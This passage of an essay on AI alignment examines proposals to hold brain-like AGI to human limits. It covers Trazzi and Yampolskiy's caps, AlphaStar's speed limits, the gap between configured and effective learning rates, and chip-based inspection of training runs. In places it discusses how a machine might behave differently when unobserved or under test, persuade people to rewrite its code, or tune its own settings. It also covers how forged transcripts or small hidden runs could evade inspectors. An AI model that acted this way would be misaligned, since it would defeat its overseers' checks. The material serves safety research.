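A machine limited to human levels of memory and computing could have almost any human motive, and probably many that are not human. Psychopaths have human-sized brains, and so did the patients who began to gamble while taking dopamine drugs. A cap would remove one departure from the human distribution, the extra intelligence whose effect on motives Byrnes says he can't predict, but it would not change the reward function or the upbringing.

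Trazzi and Yampolskiy try to influence the machine's behaviour by giving it human cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. They list 14 that might help. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, would keep the machine from successfully planning a takeover. Conservatism would make it keep its original values. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave just as well when unobserved.

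Most of these biases help only if the machine's values are already good. Conservatism preserves bad values as well as good ones, and a machine that follows the crowd or defers to authority is only as safe as those it follows. People have all these biases, yet some still plan coups and succeed. The spotlight effect is more promising, because it resembles the imagined audience that makes Byrnes ashamed to lie, but a machine could learn from experience that nobody was watching. Trazzi and Yampolskiy advise caution, since some of the biases lead to irrational behaviour.

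They also expect that a machine no smarter than a human could not persuade people to rewrite its code. This underestimates what human intelligence can do, since con artists persuade people to hand over their savings without superhuman ability.

The cap is more useful as a temporary precaution. In a forum discussion of the 2018 paper, a reader objected that the limits would work only if every developer adopted them, and a reply on the paper's behalf described them as a way to contain an AI during safety tests. Developers could log how much computing the machine used for each task, prevent it from deleting the logs, and look for bad intentions while it was still too weak to act on them and a failure would be easier to survive. But good behaviour under the cap would be weak evidence of how a larger version would behave, because a machine with few options may never face the choice that would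 reveal a bad motive.

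## AlphaStar and the limit on actions per minute

Trazzi and Yampolskiy only proposed their caps on memory and computing, but DeepMind set human limits on AlphaStar's speed. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Both play at the same time, so the player who gives orders faster has an advantage. Professionals perform hundreds of actions per minute (APM), while simple programs can perform tens of thousands.

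AlphaStar was a neural network that learned first by imitating recorded human games and then by reinforcement learning, playing against other versions of itself. It was not brain-like, and DeepMind limited it to make the contest fair, not to make it safe. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the game's makers designed it for players with human limits, and that removing those limits changes the game.

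### The first limits

In December 2018 AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO was not playing the type of army he specialises in.

DeepMind had consulted professionals about the limits. According to Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, AlphaStar was limited to 600 actions per minute (APM) over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The limits were looser over short periods because people also speed up briefly in battle. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react. People see one part of the map at a time and must move the game's camera to see the rest, but AlphaStar received data about everything its units could see, wherever they were.

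DeepMind's January 2019 post announcing the results, *AlphaStar*, gives average speeds for the matches. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) works out average and peak speeds from the recording of one game.

| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | MaNa | TLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the matches | 277 | 390 | 678 |
| Average in the second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 | – |
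| Fastest five seconds of that game | 495 | 615 | – |

TLO's average is inflated because his keyboard settings produce many actions that do nothing. But AlphaStar was slower than MaNa on every line, even at its peak.

### Speed in battle

Viewers still complained that AlphaStar was too fast. Irpan reports that they saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, far beyond any human player. Such bursts did not necessarily break the limits, because a limit of 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, and a machine that takes all 50 in the first second briefly reaches 3,000 APM.

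AlphaStar built Stalkers especially often. These units can jump short distances, but they normally lose to Immortals, a stronger unit. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so well that they wore down his Immortals and won.

Korzekwa found that MaNa peaked at 615 APM early in the second game, when he was flicking between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked at 495 in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 other professional games, players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle, but their peaks in battle were usually between 200 and 350. After discounting useless clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting, Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 450 in battle. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of battle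 14 times. These figures are rough, because Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye what counted as battle, but the gap is large.

AlphaStar was also more precise than people, because it sent its orders directly to the game as coordinates and could not misclick. People's fastest bursts mostly consist of actions that need little accuracy, such as holding down a key to repeat an order. AlphaStar's speed and accuracy might each have been within the human range, but no person combined them as it did. The earlier example of two correlated traits showed the same problem with separate ranges.

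Irpan thinks people were angry because DeepMind had broken an implied contract. DeepMind's statements about AlphaStar's average speed were true, but viewers took them to mean that AlphaStar would do nothing a person couldn't. He thinks they would have accepted a machine that openly used thousands of actions per minute. Holding a brain-like AGI to human settings would likewise invite people to infer that it would do nothing a person couldn't.

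### DeepMind's reply

In its post, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or a wider view. It cited the low average APM, the reaction delay, and a new version that had to move a camera but was almost as strong in internal tests. But the camera test provides little evidence about speed, and MaNa beat a prototype of that version that had trained for only a week. Five days after publishing the post, DeepMind added a note conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

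Irpan argues more convincingly that AlphaStar must also have made good decisions, because earlier programs had used thousands of APM without coming near professional level. This shows that speed alone was not enough to win, but AlphaStar may still have needed it. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks the question is harder than many critics believed.

According to Boing Boing, the critic Aleksi Pietikäinen suspected that the limit was so loose because AlphaStar had copied people's habit of clicking uselessly and could not unlearn it, so DeepMind was unable to restrict it to human speed. Vinyals and colleagues later reported evidence against this. The stricter limit they eventually chose did not weaken a version that had only learned to imitate people. But Pietikäinen was right that useless clicks matter. A limit based on all of a person's clicks includes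 the wasted ones, and a machine that wastes fewer can use the difference for useful actions.

### The revised limits

DeepMind limited the next version to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. The previous limit was 50, although the two versions may have counted actions differently. In a second post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind says that one of these actions could include selecting a unit, giving it an order and choosing a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit was therefore 264 actions per minute by DeepMind's count, but up to 792 by the game's.

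The new version also had to move a camera, and each move counted as one of its 22 actions. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act. It set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to unexpected events.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness in such matches. They set the limits after consulting professional players and staff at Blizzard, the game's maker. TLO approved the limits, saying that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He was by then a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, so his approval was not independent. MaNa, who was not a co-author, said the limits made for compelling games.

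The paper compares AlphaStar with its human opponents by effective actions per minute, the game's measure of how fast a player acts, excluding wasted actions. Players choose one of three types of army: Terran, Protoss or Zerg.

| Army | Player | Average | Exceeded 0.1% of the time | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | People | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
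| Protoss | People | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | People | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

The second version of AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average but slower at its peak. Judged only by averages, the second version would seem to have the greater speed advantage, but the first drew the complaints.

The human maximum of 4,166 actions per minute would make a poor limit, because a machine could make 69 different, accurate moves per second and still count as within the human range. Nobody's fingers can move that fast. The figure probably comes from a player holding down a key, since Korzekwa notes that a computer can be set to repeat a key more than 100 times per second.

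The paper does not separate battles from the rest of the game. Korzekwa looked at recordings of online games in which players thought they had faced the new version of AlphaStar. In those games, its APM never exceeded 380, and the peaks occurred outside battle.

### How the limited version performed

DeepMind entered the new version anonymously in Blizzard's online rankings. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three armies, and ranked above 99.8% of active players in Europe. In its final 90 games it won 25 of 30 as Protoss, and 18 of 30 with each of the other armies.

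Vinyals and colleagues put AlphaStar's best rating, as Protoss, at 6,275 and TLO's at 6,334. By their formula, AlphaStar would be expected to win about 46% of games against him, whereas the first version had won all five of theirs. The tighter speed limit may not be the reason, because the new version also had to use a camera and play all three armies on several maps, and TLO had not been playing his usual army in the earlier match.

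A more controlled experiment tested the speed limit separately. The researchers trained versions of AlphaStar under different limits, using one army and one map, and rated their strength:

| Limit, compared with the one chosen | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing it made AlphaStar weaker. By the paper's formula, the version with the chosen limit would beat the unlimited one about 59% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent too much of their training perfecting their control of units and too little learning varied strategies. The training runs were short, so an unlimited version might have caught up with more training. But the result suggests that a limit during training can change what a machine learns as well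 as how fast it acts.

AlphaStar did not play like a human, even though it acted at human speed and had learned from 971,000 recorded human games. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said in DeepMind's October post that it had the speed of the best professionals but strategies entirely its own. In the online games that Korzekwa describes, the suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes trapped themselves in their own base with their buildings. They also never used the keyboard shortcuts that good players use to select groups of units.

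### What a limit has to specify

Two players can have the same average speed and very different speeds when it matters. Suppose a minute of play includes a ten-second battle:

| | Steady player | Uneven player |
|---|---|---|
| 50 quiet seconds | 3 per second, 150 actions | 2 per second, 100 actions |
| 10 seconds of battle | 3 per second, 30 actions | 8 per second, 80 actions |
| Whole minute | 180 actions | 180 actions |

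Both players average 180 APM, but during the battle the uneven player makes 80 actions while the steady player makes 30. The uneven player's rate during the battle is 480 APM, close to AlphaStar's peak in its second game against MaNa.

A system trained to win under a limit on its average actions per minute will tend to spread its actions unevenly. An action in a quiet moment counts as much toward the limit as one in battle, but the action in battle usually does more to win the game. Training therefore shifts actions from quiet moments into battles until another limit stops it. For people, that other limit is how fast they can think and move their fingers, which a machine lacks unless its designer adds it.

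Adding a five-second limit reduces the problem, but even the revised limit of 22 actions in five seconds would in principle allow all 22 in one second. Irpan suggested a limit over about one second for this reason. The designer also has to say when the limit applies, because 600 APM is ordinary for a professional giving routine orders at their own base but apparently unheard of in battle. A usable human range for speed would therefore give the most actions people make at a stated accuracy over each length of time, with separate figures for battle and other play.

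### From clicks to reward gains

AlphaStar could make fewer actions in quiet moments and more in battle. A fixed reward gain does not have quite the same weakness, because the designer writes it as a constant, so its average and peak are equal.

Many of the other quantities vary. In Byrnes's model of sympathy, arousal multiplies the gain, so a machine whose average arousal matched a human's could still react far more strongly than any person in a few situations. Learning rates can vary in the same way. Suppose a rule limits the average learning rate to 0.3. One machine uses 0.3 for every update. Another uses 0.25 for nine updates out of ten and 0.75 for the tenth, which also averages 0.3. If the updates at 0.75 are the ones about its overseer's reactions, the second machine revises its view of what the overseer wants two and a half times as fast as the first. Developers who tuned the settings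 for performance might find such a loophole without looking for it, and so might a machine that tuned its own settings.

Even a constant gain can produce rewards far above the human peak, as in the earlier example of the unwanted drug, so the reward from any single event would also need a limit.

Limiting AlphaStar's speed was easier than limiting a reward gain would be. The game records every order, and DeepMind could enforce the limit with a program between AlphaStar and the game. Korzekwa still found it much harder than he had expected to say whether AlphaStar played at human speed, and he expects such comparisons to be harder outside games. Viewers could also see the Stalkers moving too fast, whereas a reward gain is inside the machine, and an inspector would have to find it there or infer it from behaviour. A gain that was too high might make no visible difference until a rare situation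 arose.

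## Checking the settings of a finished system

Before relying on a limit on a machine's learning rate or reward gains, people would want to know whether the code contains the value the developer declared, whether the running machine behaves as if it had that value, and whether an outsider can confirm either. The code could contain the declared value while the machine behaves as if it had a different one.

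### Reading the code

The learning rate listed in a system's source code may not be the one that shaped the system during training. In one simulation by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), a setting rewarded a neural network for keeping its choices varied. The researchers lowered this setting steadily from 1 to 0 during training, so an inspector who read only the final value would have found 0 and missed the higher values used earlier.

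Later code can also cancel a declared setting. Suppose a developer declares a gain of 1 on the reward for company and 2 on the reward for praise. If a later line divides each kind of reward by its own recent average size, which can make training more stable, the gains cancel out and the two drives count equally.

The learning rate may not mean what it means in a study of people. Wang's team used a common training method that rescales each change to the network according to the size of recent changes, so a learning rate of 0.1 does not move an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, as it would in a study of people. An inspector would therefore have to read the whole program and the history of its settings, which is laborious but possible.

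### A network that learned with frozen weights

An inspector who knew every setting would still not know how fast the machine learns. Wang and colleagues showed why in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes that dopamine slowly trains the front of the brain to become a second, faster learning system.

They used a small recurrent network, in which the units' activity at one step feeds back into them at the next. Such a network can hold information in its weights, which change only when the training program changes them, and in its activity, which changes at every step and can carry a trace of what has just happened.

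The network repeatedly chose left or right, and each choice had some chance of a reward. At every step it received its previous choice and the reward that followed. The chances stayed the same within a round but changed between rounds, so the network had to find the better option again in each round. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights over many rounds.

The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems of 100 choices each. In each problem, the network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, which showed that it could learn without changing its weights. It settled sooner when the chances of reward were 25% and 75% than when they were 40% and 60%, and it learned about as efficiently as standard programs designed for such problems.

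The network now learned through changes in its activity, and how it learned depended on the tasks it had trained on. When the two options' chances of reward always added up to 100% in training, the network found the better option faster, because a missing reward on the left was also evidence for the right. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), from the same group, gives the details of these tests and notes that the learned method can differ in arbitrary ways from the one used to train the network.

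In another simulation, Wang's team measured the speed of this learning. They copied a game that Behrens and colleagues had given to people in 2007, with 100 choices in a stable phase and 100 in a volatile one. In the stable phase, one option was rewarded 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, each option's chance of reward switched between 80% and 20% every 25 choices. The researchers trained a network of 48 units on 40,000 rounds of similar games, then froze its weights.

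They then analysed the network's choices as psychologists would analyse a volunteer's. Taking the choices ten at a time, they found the learning rate that made the simple update rule fit them best. They tested this method on a simulated learner with a known learning rate, and it recovered that rate. Like the people in the original study, the network learned faster in the volatile phase. The rates fitted to its behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used in the training program.

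### Configured and effective learning rates

The rate in the program is the configured learning rate. The rate at which behaviour in fact adapts is the effective learning rate, a term that *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses for Wang's result. A single unit is enough to show how they come apart. Suppose its activity h follows this rule:

h ← h + w(r − h)

Here r is the latest reward and w is a connection weight. This is the familiar update rule, with the activity as the estimate and the weight as the learning rate. The configured rate affects only how quickly training changes w. If each training step raises w by 0.00005, 10,000 steps take it from 0 to 0.5. After that, a single reward moves the estimate halfway to r, even with the weights frozen. A learner that used 0.00005 directly in the update rule would need nearly 14,000 rewards of the same size to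 move as far.

A strict cap on the configured rate would not prevent this. If the developer made the rate ten times smaller, training would take ten times as many steps and could still end with w at 0.5.

Fast learning of this kind needs a network that can hold information in its activity, receives its own actions and rewards as input, and is trained on a series of related problems. A brain-like AGI would probably meet all these conditions, but they do not guarantee success. In a harder task, where the network had to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward, only 28% of 50 trained networks reached top performance.

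Animals seem to learn at two speeds as well. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori and colleagues (2023) trained mice on a game whose odds kept reversing. The mice needed synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex to improve from one session to the next. Once they were experts, they could follow the reversals from trial to trial without those changes. In rats, learning the rule by which food ran out and returned changed prefrontal activity, and with it how the animals learned values from rewards, according to *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*.

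If people are like Wang's networks, the learning rates that psychologists fit to their choices are effective rates. Eckstein's players had an average rate of 0.22 in the butterfly game, but their synapses may have changed far more slowly. A developer who entered 0.22 as the configured rate would be using an effective rate in its place. The developer might do better to get a human effective rate by choosing the training problems, since Wang's networks learned to suit the problems they practised on. A machine trained in an environment that changes about as often as the human one might learn at about a human rate.

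### Learning within a conversation

Large language models also learn without changing their weights, which engineers call in-context learning. A user can show a model a few examples of an invented code, and it will often decipher the next message. OIST's textbook describes in-context learning as solving different tasks from the text of the prompt, with the weights unchanged.

Models can also learn from reward in this way. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt a task, gave its answer a numerical score, and asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and scores in view. Its answers improved over the rounds, even though the configured learning rate was in effect zero because nothing was updating the weights.

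When a conversation with a language model ends, whatever the model learned from it disappears unless someone stores the text. Wang's team similarly reset their network's activity before each new problem. A brain-like AGI would run continuously, so it might never have such a reset, and what it learned in its activity could later shape its weights.

### Giving the machine the games that people played

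If testers cannot determine the effective learning rate from the code, they can measure it as psychologists do. They would have the machine play the butterfly, box and key games under the same rules as people, fit the same models to its choices in the same way, and compare the results.

Researchers already measure such settings in language models. Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave models simple choice games and fitted learning rates to their answers. The models learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones, a bias psychologists have also found in people.

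If a machine learned the box game more slowly than nearly all of Eckstein's players, this mismatch would show that it was not learning the game as people do, whatever its code contained.

Agreement is harder to interpret, even leaving aside how unreliable the human figures are. Wang's network learned faster when the odds were volatile, as people do, yet it had only 48 units and no drives beyond winning rewards. A machine can also match people because it has learned to predict them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people it had not seen, usually better than psychologists' models could. Such a system should do well on a test of human-like choices, even though nobody gave it human reward gains.

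Testers could make the comparison harder to pass by accident. They could use several games, since a machine that matched people's average learning rate in each one would also have matched how people adjust that rate between games. They could also estimate the rate over short stretches of play, as Wang's team did, because an average can hide bursts of fast learning.

Tests of a finished machine would sample only a small fraction of the situations it encounters. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* gives the example of an adult watching several children in a playground, who should monitor the risk-taking child more closely. A machine might likewise have one effective learning rate for coloured boxes and another for its overseer's moods. If it learned abnormally fast in one kind of situation out of every 1,000, then 300 tests chosen at random would have a 74% chance of missing the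 problem. A machine might also behave differently during tests if it could tell them from ordinary work.

Testers of a machine have an advantage over psychologists because they can interfere with its workings. They could freeze its weights and let it play again to see how much of its learning took place in its activity rather than in its weights. They could also look for the parts that control how fast it learns. In Wang's network, about 37% of the units tracked how volatile the game was. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly. Finding the equivalent parts in a machine with billions of units would be much harder, but would give better evidence than a fitted number alone.

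### A fly's wiring and its missing settings

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they know a brain's wiring but not its settings. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain, based on a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

Other researchers had traced the map in electron microscope images, so the model's wiring came from measurement. A machine learning program had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the modellers used those predictions to decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. They assumed the rest. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, made each neuron silent until others excited it, and used one adjustable number for the strength of a single synapse. The model did not include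 learning.

The model still made good predictions. When the modellers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, it identified other neurons that respond to taste and that real flies need to start feeding. It also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

Real neurons are not electrically identical, so the model got these behaviours right with settings that were certainly wrong in detail. That is encouraging for predicting feeding, but it also shows the risk of inferring a machine's settings from its behaviour, because several sets of values may produce the same result in the circuits tested.

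Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this ambiguity in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They gave two artificial networks identical connections but neurons with different properties, and trained one to reproduce the other's behaviour. The shared wiring often did little to make their internal activity agree. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove most of the ambiguity.

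The maps are also improving. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates and colleagues, 2025) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals towards the legs and wings. A more complete map still does not supply the missing properties of the neurons. Inspectors of a machine would have an advantage because they could in principle record every unit, but they would then have to work out which recordings mattered.

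### Confirming a training run from outside

So far the inspector has had full access to the machine. An inspector from a rival company or a foreign government would have much less, and the developer might be trying to deceive them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check how a developer had trained a large neural network without making the developer publish its secrets.

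The scheme starts with software built into the specialised chips in data centres. At random moments, the software briefly pauses the chip's work and copies the part of the network's weights that the chip is holding. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores only a hash of it. A hash is a short string of digits that identifies the copy, because in practice nobody can find different weights that produce the same string.

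The developer must also keep a transcript of the training run. It contains the data in training order, the settings, the random numbers that started the run, and complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read off the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that would have led to the hashed weights.

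The inspectors repeat only a few stretches of the training run, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. Each stretch lies between two saved copies of the system. The inspectors start from the earlier copy, train it with the declared data and settings, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They could do this on a sealed-off set of computers that both sides trust, so that the data and settings never leave it.

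Inspectors could detect a false learning rate by repeating part of the training with the declared settings. In the simplest case, where each change to the weights is proportional to the rate, if a developer declared 0.10 but used 0.11, the inspectors' changes would be 9% smaller than the developer's. They would notice this if the hardware's own variation was smaller than 9%. Chips do not reproduce long calculations exactly, but Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made training runs of modest size match exactly on different types of graphics chip by recording how the original run had rounded its numbers.

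Shavit lists facts that inspectors could confirm in this way, including the total computing used, properties of the training data, settings such as the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and the finished network's scores on agreed tests. The same transcript could include the configured value of a learning rate or a reward gain. But the chips log weights and not activity, so the log would not show an effective learning rate like the one Wang's team found. Inspectors would also have to run behavioural tests on the finished network.

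The scheme also needs a reliable way to detect forged training transcripts, which nobody has yet found. A determined developer might construct one that ends in the right weights, and researchers have already defeated early detection methods. One remedy would be to make the developer commit to the data and settings before training starts. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to a machine that keeps learning from its own experience, as a brain-like AGI does, because nobody can list that experience in advance.

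Later proposals add sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. A forger would have to defeat several at once. That report deals with AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

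### How small a run can inspectors find?

Inspectors also have to find training runs that a developer has not declared, and here the size of the run is decisive. Suppose each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, and the saves occur at random. Over 30 days, the chance that a chip saves at least once is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. If a forbidden run occupies 1% of all chips for that long, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence. To have a 90% chance of finding some, the inspectors must examine this many chips:

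ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 240

If a training run occupies only one chip in 10,000, inspectors must examine about 24,000 chips. For runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover a world stock of 10 million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for nuclear sites in 2021. The scheme does not cover small runs. It also excludes gaming computers, because checking them would mean policing private citizens.

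Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to fall into this gap. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes a scenario in which it needs so little computing power, even to train from scratch, that tracking training runs worldwide would be "an unprecedented challenge". The gaming card he thinks could probably run a human-level AGI is also widely available. He notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that its maker had apparently sold 130,000 by early 2023, mostly to individuals. He thinks that in this case only something like totalitarian surveillance could keep the technology under control.

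Twenty years of experience is about 630 million seconds. Multiplying that by the operations a brain-like machine needs per second gives a rough estimate of the total computing for one upbringing, if learning takes no more computing than thinking. The last column uses Shavit's figure for the H100, a data-centre chip, running at full speed.

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Operations for 20 years | Days on one H100 |
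|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes, with his extra factor of 100 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 7 |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 6 × 10²² | 730 |
| 10¹⁷ | a commenter who expects chips to waste effort on missing connections | 6 × 10²⁵ | 730,000 |

The smallest training run for which Shavit calculates the number of inspections is GPT-3's, which took about 3,600 H100-days. By Byrnes's lowest estimate, someone could complete the system's upbringing on one gaming card in three months. By the commenter's estimate, it would occupy 2,000 H100s for a year, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it.

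Byrnes's figures may be too low for several reasons. Commenters on his hardware post argue that memory would be the bottleneck. One calculates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 gaming cards just to fetch its numbers from memory fast enough. Another estimates 960 data-centre chips costing perhaps $50 million, easily affordable for an AI company but not for a hobbyist. *Brain Efficiency* argues more broadly that if brains are already close to the physical limits of efficiency, an AGI would need computing and data on a similar scale. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second five years after its first demonstration, equal to about 3,600 of Byrnes's gaming cards.

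Byrnes replies that a programmer need not copy the brain synapse by synapse, and that the forecasters may have been thinking of a less capable machine made by scaling up language models. His estimate of the computing needed to run an AGI is better argued than the table's assumption about training one. He notes that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times higher for language models than for brains, and says he has no great explanation. If a brain-like AGI had a ratio like that of language models, even the figure in the table's first row would rise to 6 × 10²⁷ operations, far too many to hide.

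The first working version may also be much less efficient than later ones, in which case it would need a large data centre that inspectors could watch. Byrnes doubts this, because people do far more tinkering on small machines than on large ones, and a start-up or university group might build it first. Even if he is wrong, inspection would work only until programmers made the software efficient enough to run on smaller machines.

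Some proposals would cover smaller groups of chips than Shavit's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A single gaming card is still far below that threshold.

Low computing needs would make it easier for inspectors to check a declared run. If a developer declared a run that took seven days on one chip, the inspectors could repeat all of it instead of a few stretches, provided the developer had recorded all the machine's inputs and actions. They could then be fairly sure of the configured settings of every machine they were shown, but this check would not find machines that had been hidden from them.

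## Incentives to exceed human capacity, speed and numbers

Developers have a reason to break the limits, which adds to inspectors' work. A machine with more neurons than a person, faster thoughts or thousands of copies could do work that one human-sized machine can't, or finish it sooner. More capacity, more speed and more copies bring the owner different gains. They also weaken Byrnes's easy argument for safety to different degrees, because that argument relies on the machine resembling people in every respect.

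### An economy of copied people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which engineers scan people's brains and run them as software emulations, or "ems". Unlike a brain-like AGI, an em starts with the memories and habits of the person scanned. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Each em's capacity and drives therefore stay roughly human, but its owner can freely change its speed and the number of copies.

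Hanson predicts how ems will behave from what social scientists know about people, but he expects ems to live as no person ever has. He expects most of them to be temporary copies that end after a short task, and most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample will presumably choose the most "robot-like" people. Findings about ordinary people would then be a poor guide to ems, even though every em would be a copy of a real person.

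Cheap copying also pushes wages down. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explains that as long as a software mind earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone will make another copy. The extra copies bid up the price of computing and compete for the same jobs, until wages barely cover the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

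When profit margins are thin, small advantages determine which designs survive. Suppose hardware for one mind rents for £95 a day, and a machine within human limits earns £100. A competitor relaxes one limit and gets £120 of work a day from the same hardware. The competitor can keep renting more hardware until the rent rises above £100, when the limited machine no longer earns enough to cover it. With larger margins, the limited machine's owner could have accepted earning a little less.

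Hanson also expects the world economy to double every few weeks. Caplan replies in another Econlib post (2016) that even monthly doubling would require extraordinary evidence, which Hanson does not have. But the pressure on wages requires only cheap copies and a competitive market, so it does not depend on that forecast.

### More capacity

Byrnes gives the example of a machine with ten times as many virtual neurons as a skull could hold, but in *Response to Blake Richards* he expects people eventually to build one with 100 times as many neurons as the human cortex. He argues that there is a limit to how complex an idea a person can hold in mind at once. People have to break anything more complex into pieces and examine them in turn, and may miss connections between the pieces. A larger machine could consider the whole idea at once. Byrnes treats this benefit as more speculative than the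 gains from speed and copying.

A brain-like AGI with 100 times as many neurons as a human would need roughly 100 times the memory and computing power, if each neuron has the usual number of connections. The owner could use the same hardware to run 100 human-sized machines, which would be better for any job that divides into human-sized pieces. The large machine is worth its cost only for problems that a team of human-sized machines would solve much more slowly or not at all. Nobody knows how much of the economy consists of such problems.

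Extra capacity makes predictions based on people least reliable, because they have to extrapolate beyond the human range. In the three studies of cortical neurons described earlier, the person with the most neurons had no more than about 2.5 times as many as the person with the fewest. A researcher might find that honesty rises slightly with each tenfold increase in neurons. The person with the most would have about 1.6 times as many as someone in the middle of the range, which is about 0.2 of a tenfold step (10⁰·² ≈ 1.6), while a machine with ten times as many as someone in the middle would be a full step above.

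Any error in the slope of the trend would therefore affect the forecast for the machine five times as much as the forecast for the person at the top of the range, or ten times as much if the machine had 100 times the neurons. Both figures assume that the trend continues in a straight line, which is the kind of extrapolation Byrnes said he would hesitate to make.

### More speed

Byrnes expects that an AGI will eventually think 100 times as fast as a person. He reasons that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than the brain's components, so an AGI could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at parallel processing and still be 100 times as fast.

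According to Hanson, the cost of running an em (a brain emulation) is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. One em at 100 times human speed therefore costs about as much as 100 ems at human speed. The owner gets about the same amount of thinking for the money, but gets it sooner.

Faster thinking helps most when each step of a job depends on the one before. Suppose a research project needs 100 days of human thinking and 100 days of waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 101 days instead of 200. At 1,000 times human speed it would need 100.1 days, so the owner would pay ten times as much for hardware to save less than a day. Jobs with little waiting, such as writing software, benefit much more. Hanson expects managers and programmers to be among the fast brain emulations, but thinks faster minds would do little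 to speed up economic growth.

A fast machine could have every setting that affects its thinking within the human range, but its surroundings would still be unlike a person's. At 100 times human speed, a sentence that takes someone 10 seconds to say would last nearly 17 minutes for the machine. An overseer who checked on it once a day would leave it alone for 100 days of its own time. Its memory would also cover a shorter period of outside time, unless the designer adjusted its learning rate.

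In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that human social drives have only operated in human bodies and cultures and at human speed. Fast machines could keep one another company, but would then develop their own culture. Ten years at 100 times human speed would give them the equivalent of 1,000 years to change their customs. Hanson expects ems of different speeds to form a class system, with the fastest at the top. Ordinary people would be among the slowest minds in such a society, so a machine that had learned to seek approval might care much less about theirs.

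### More copies

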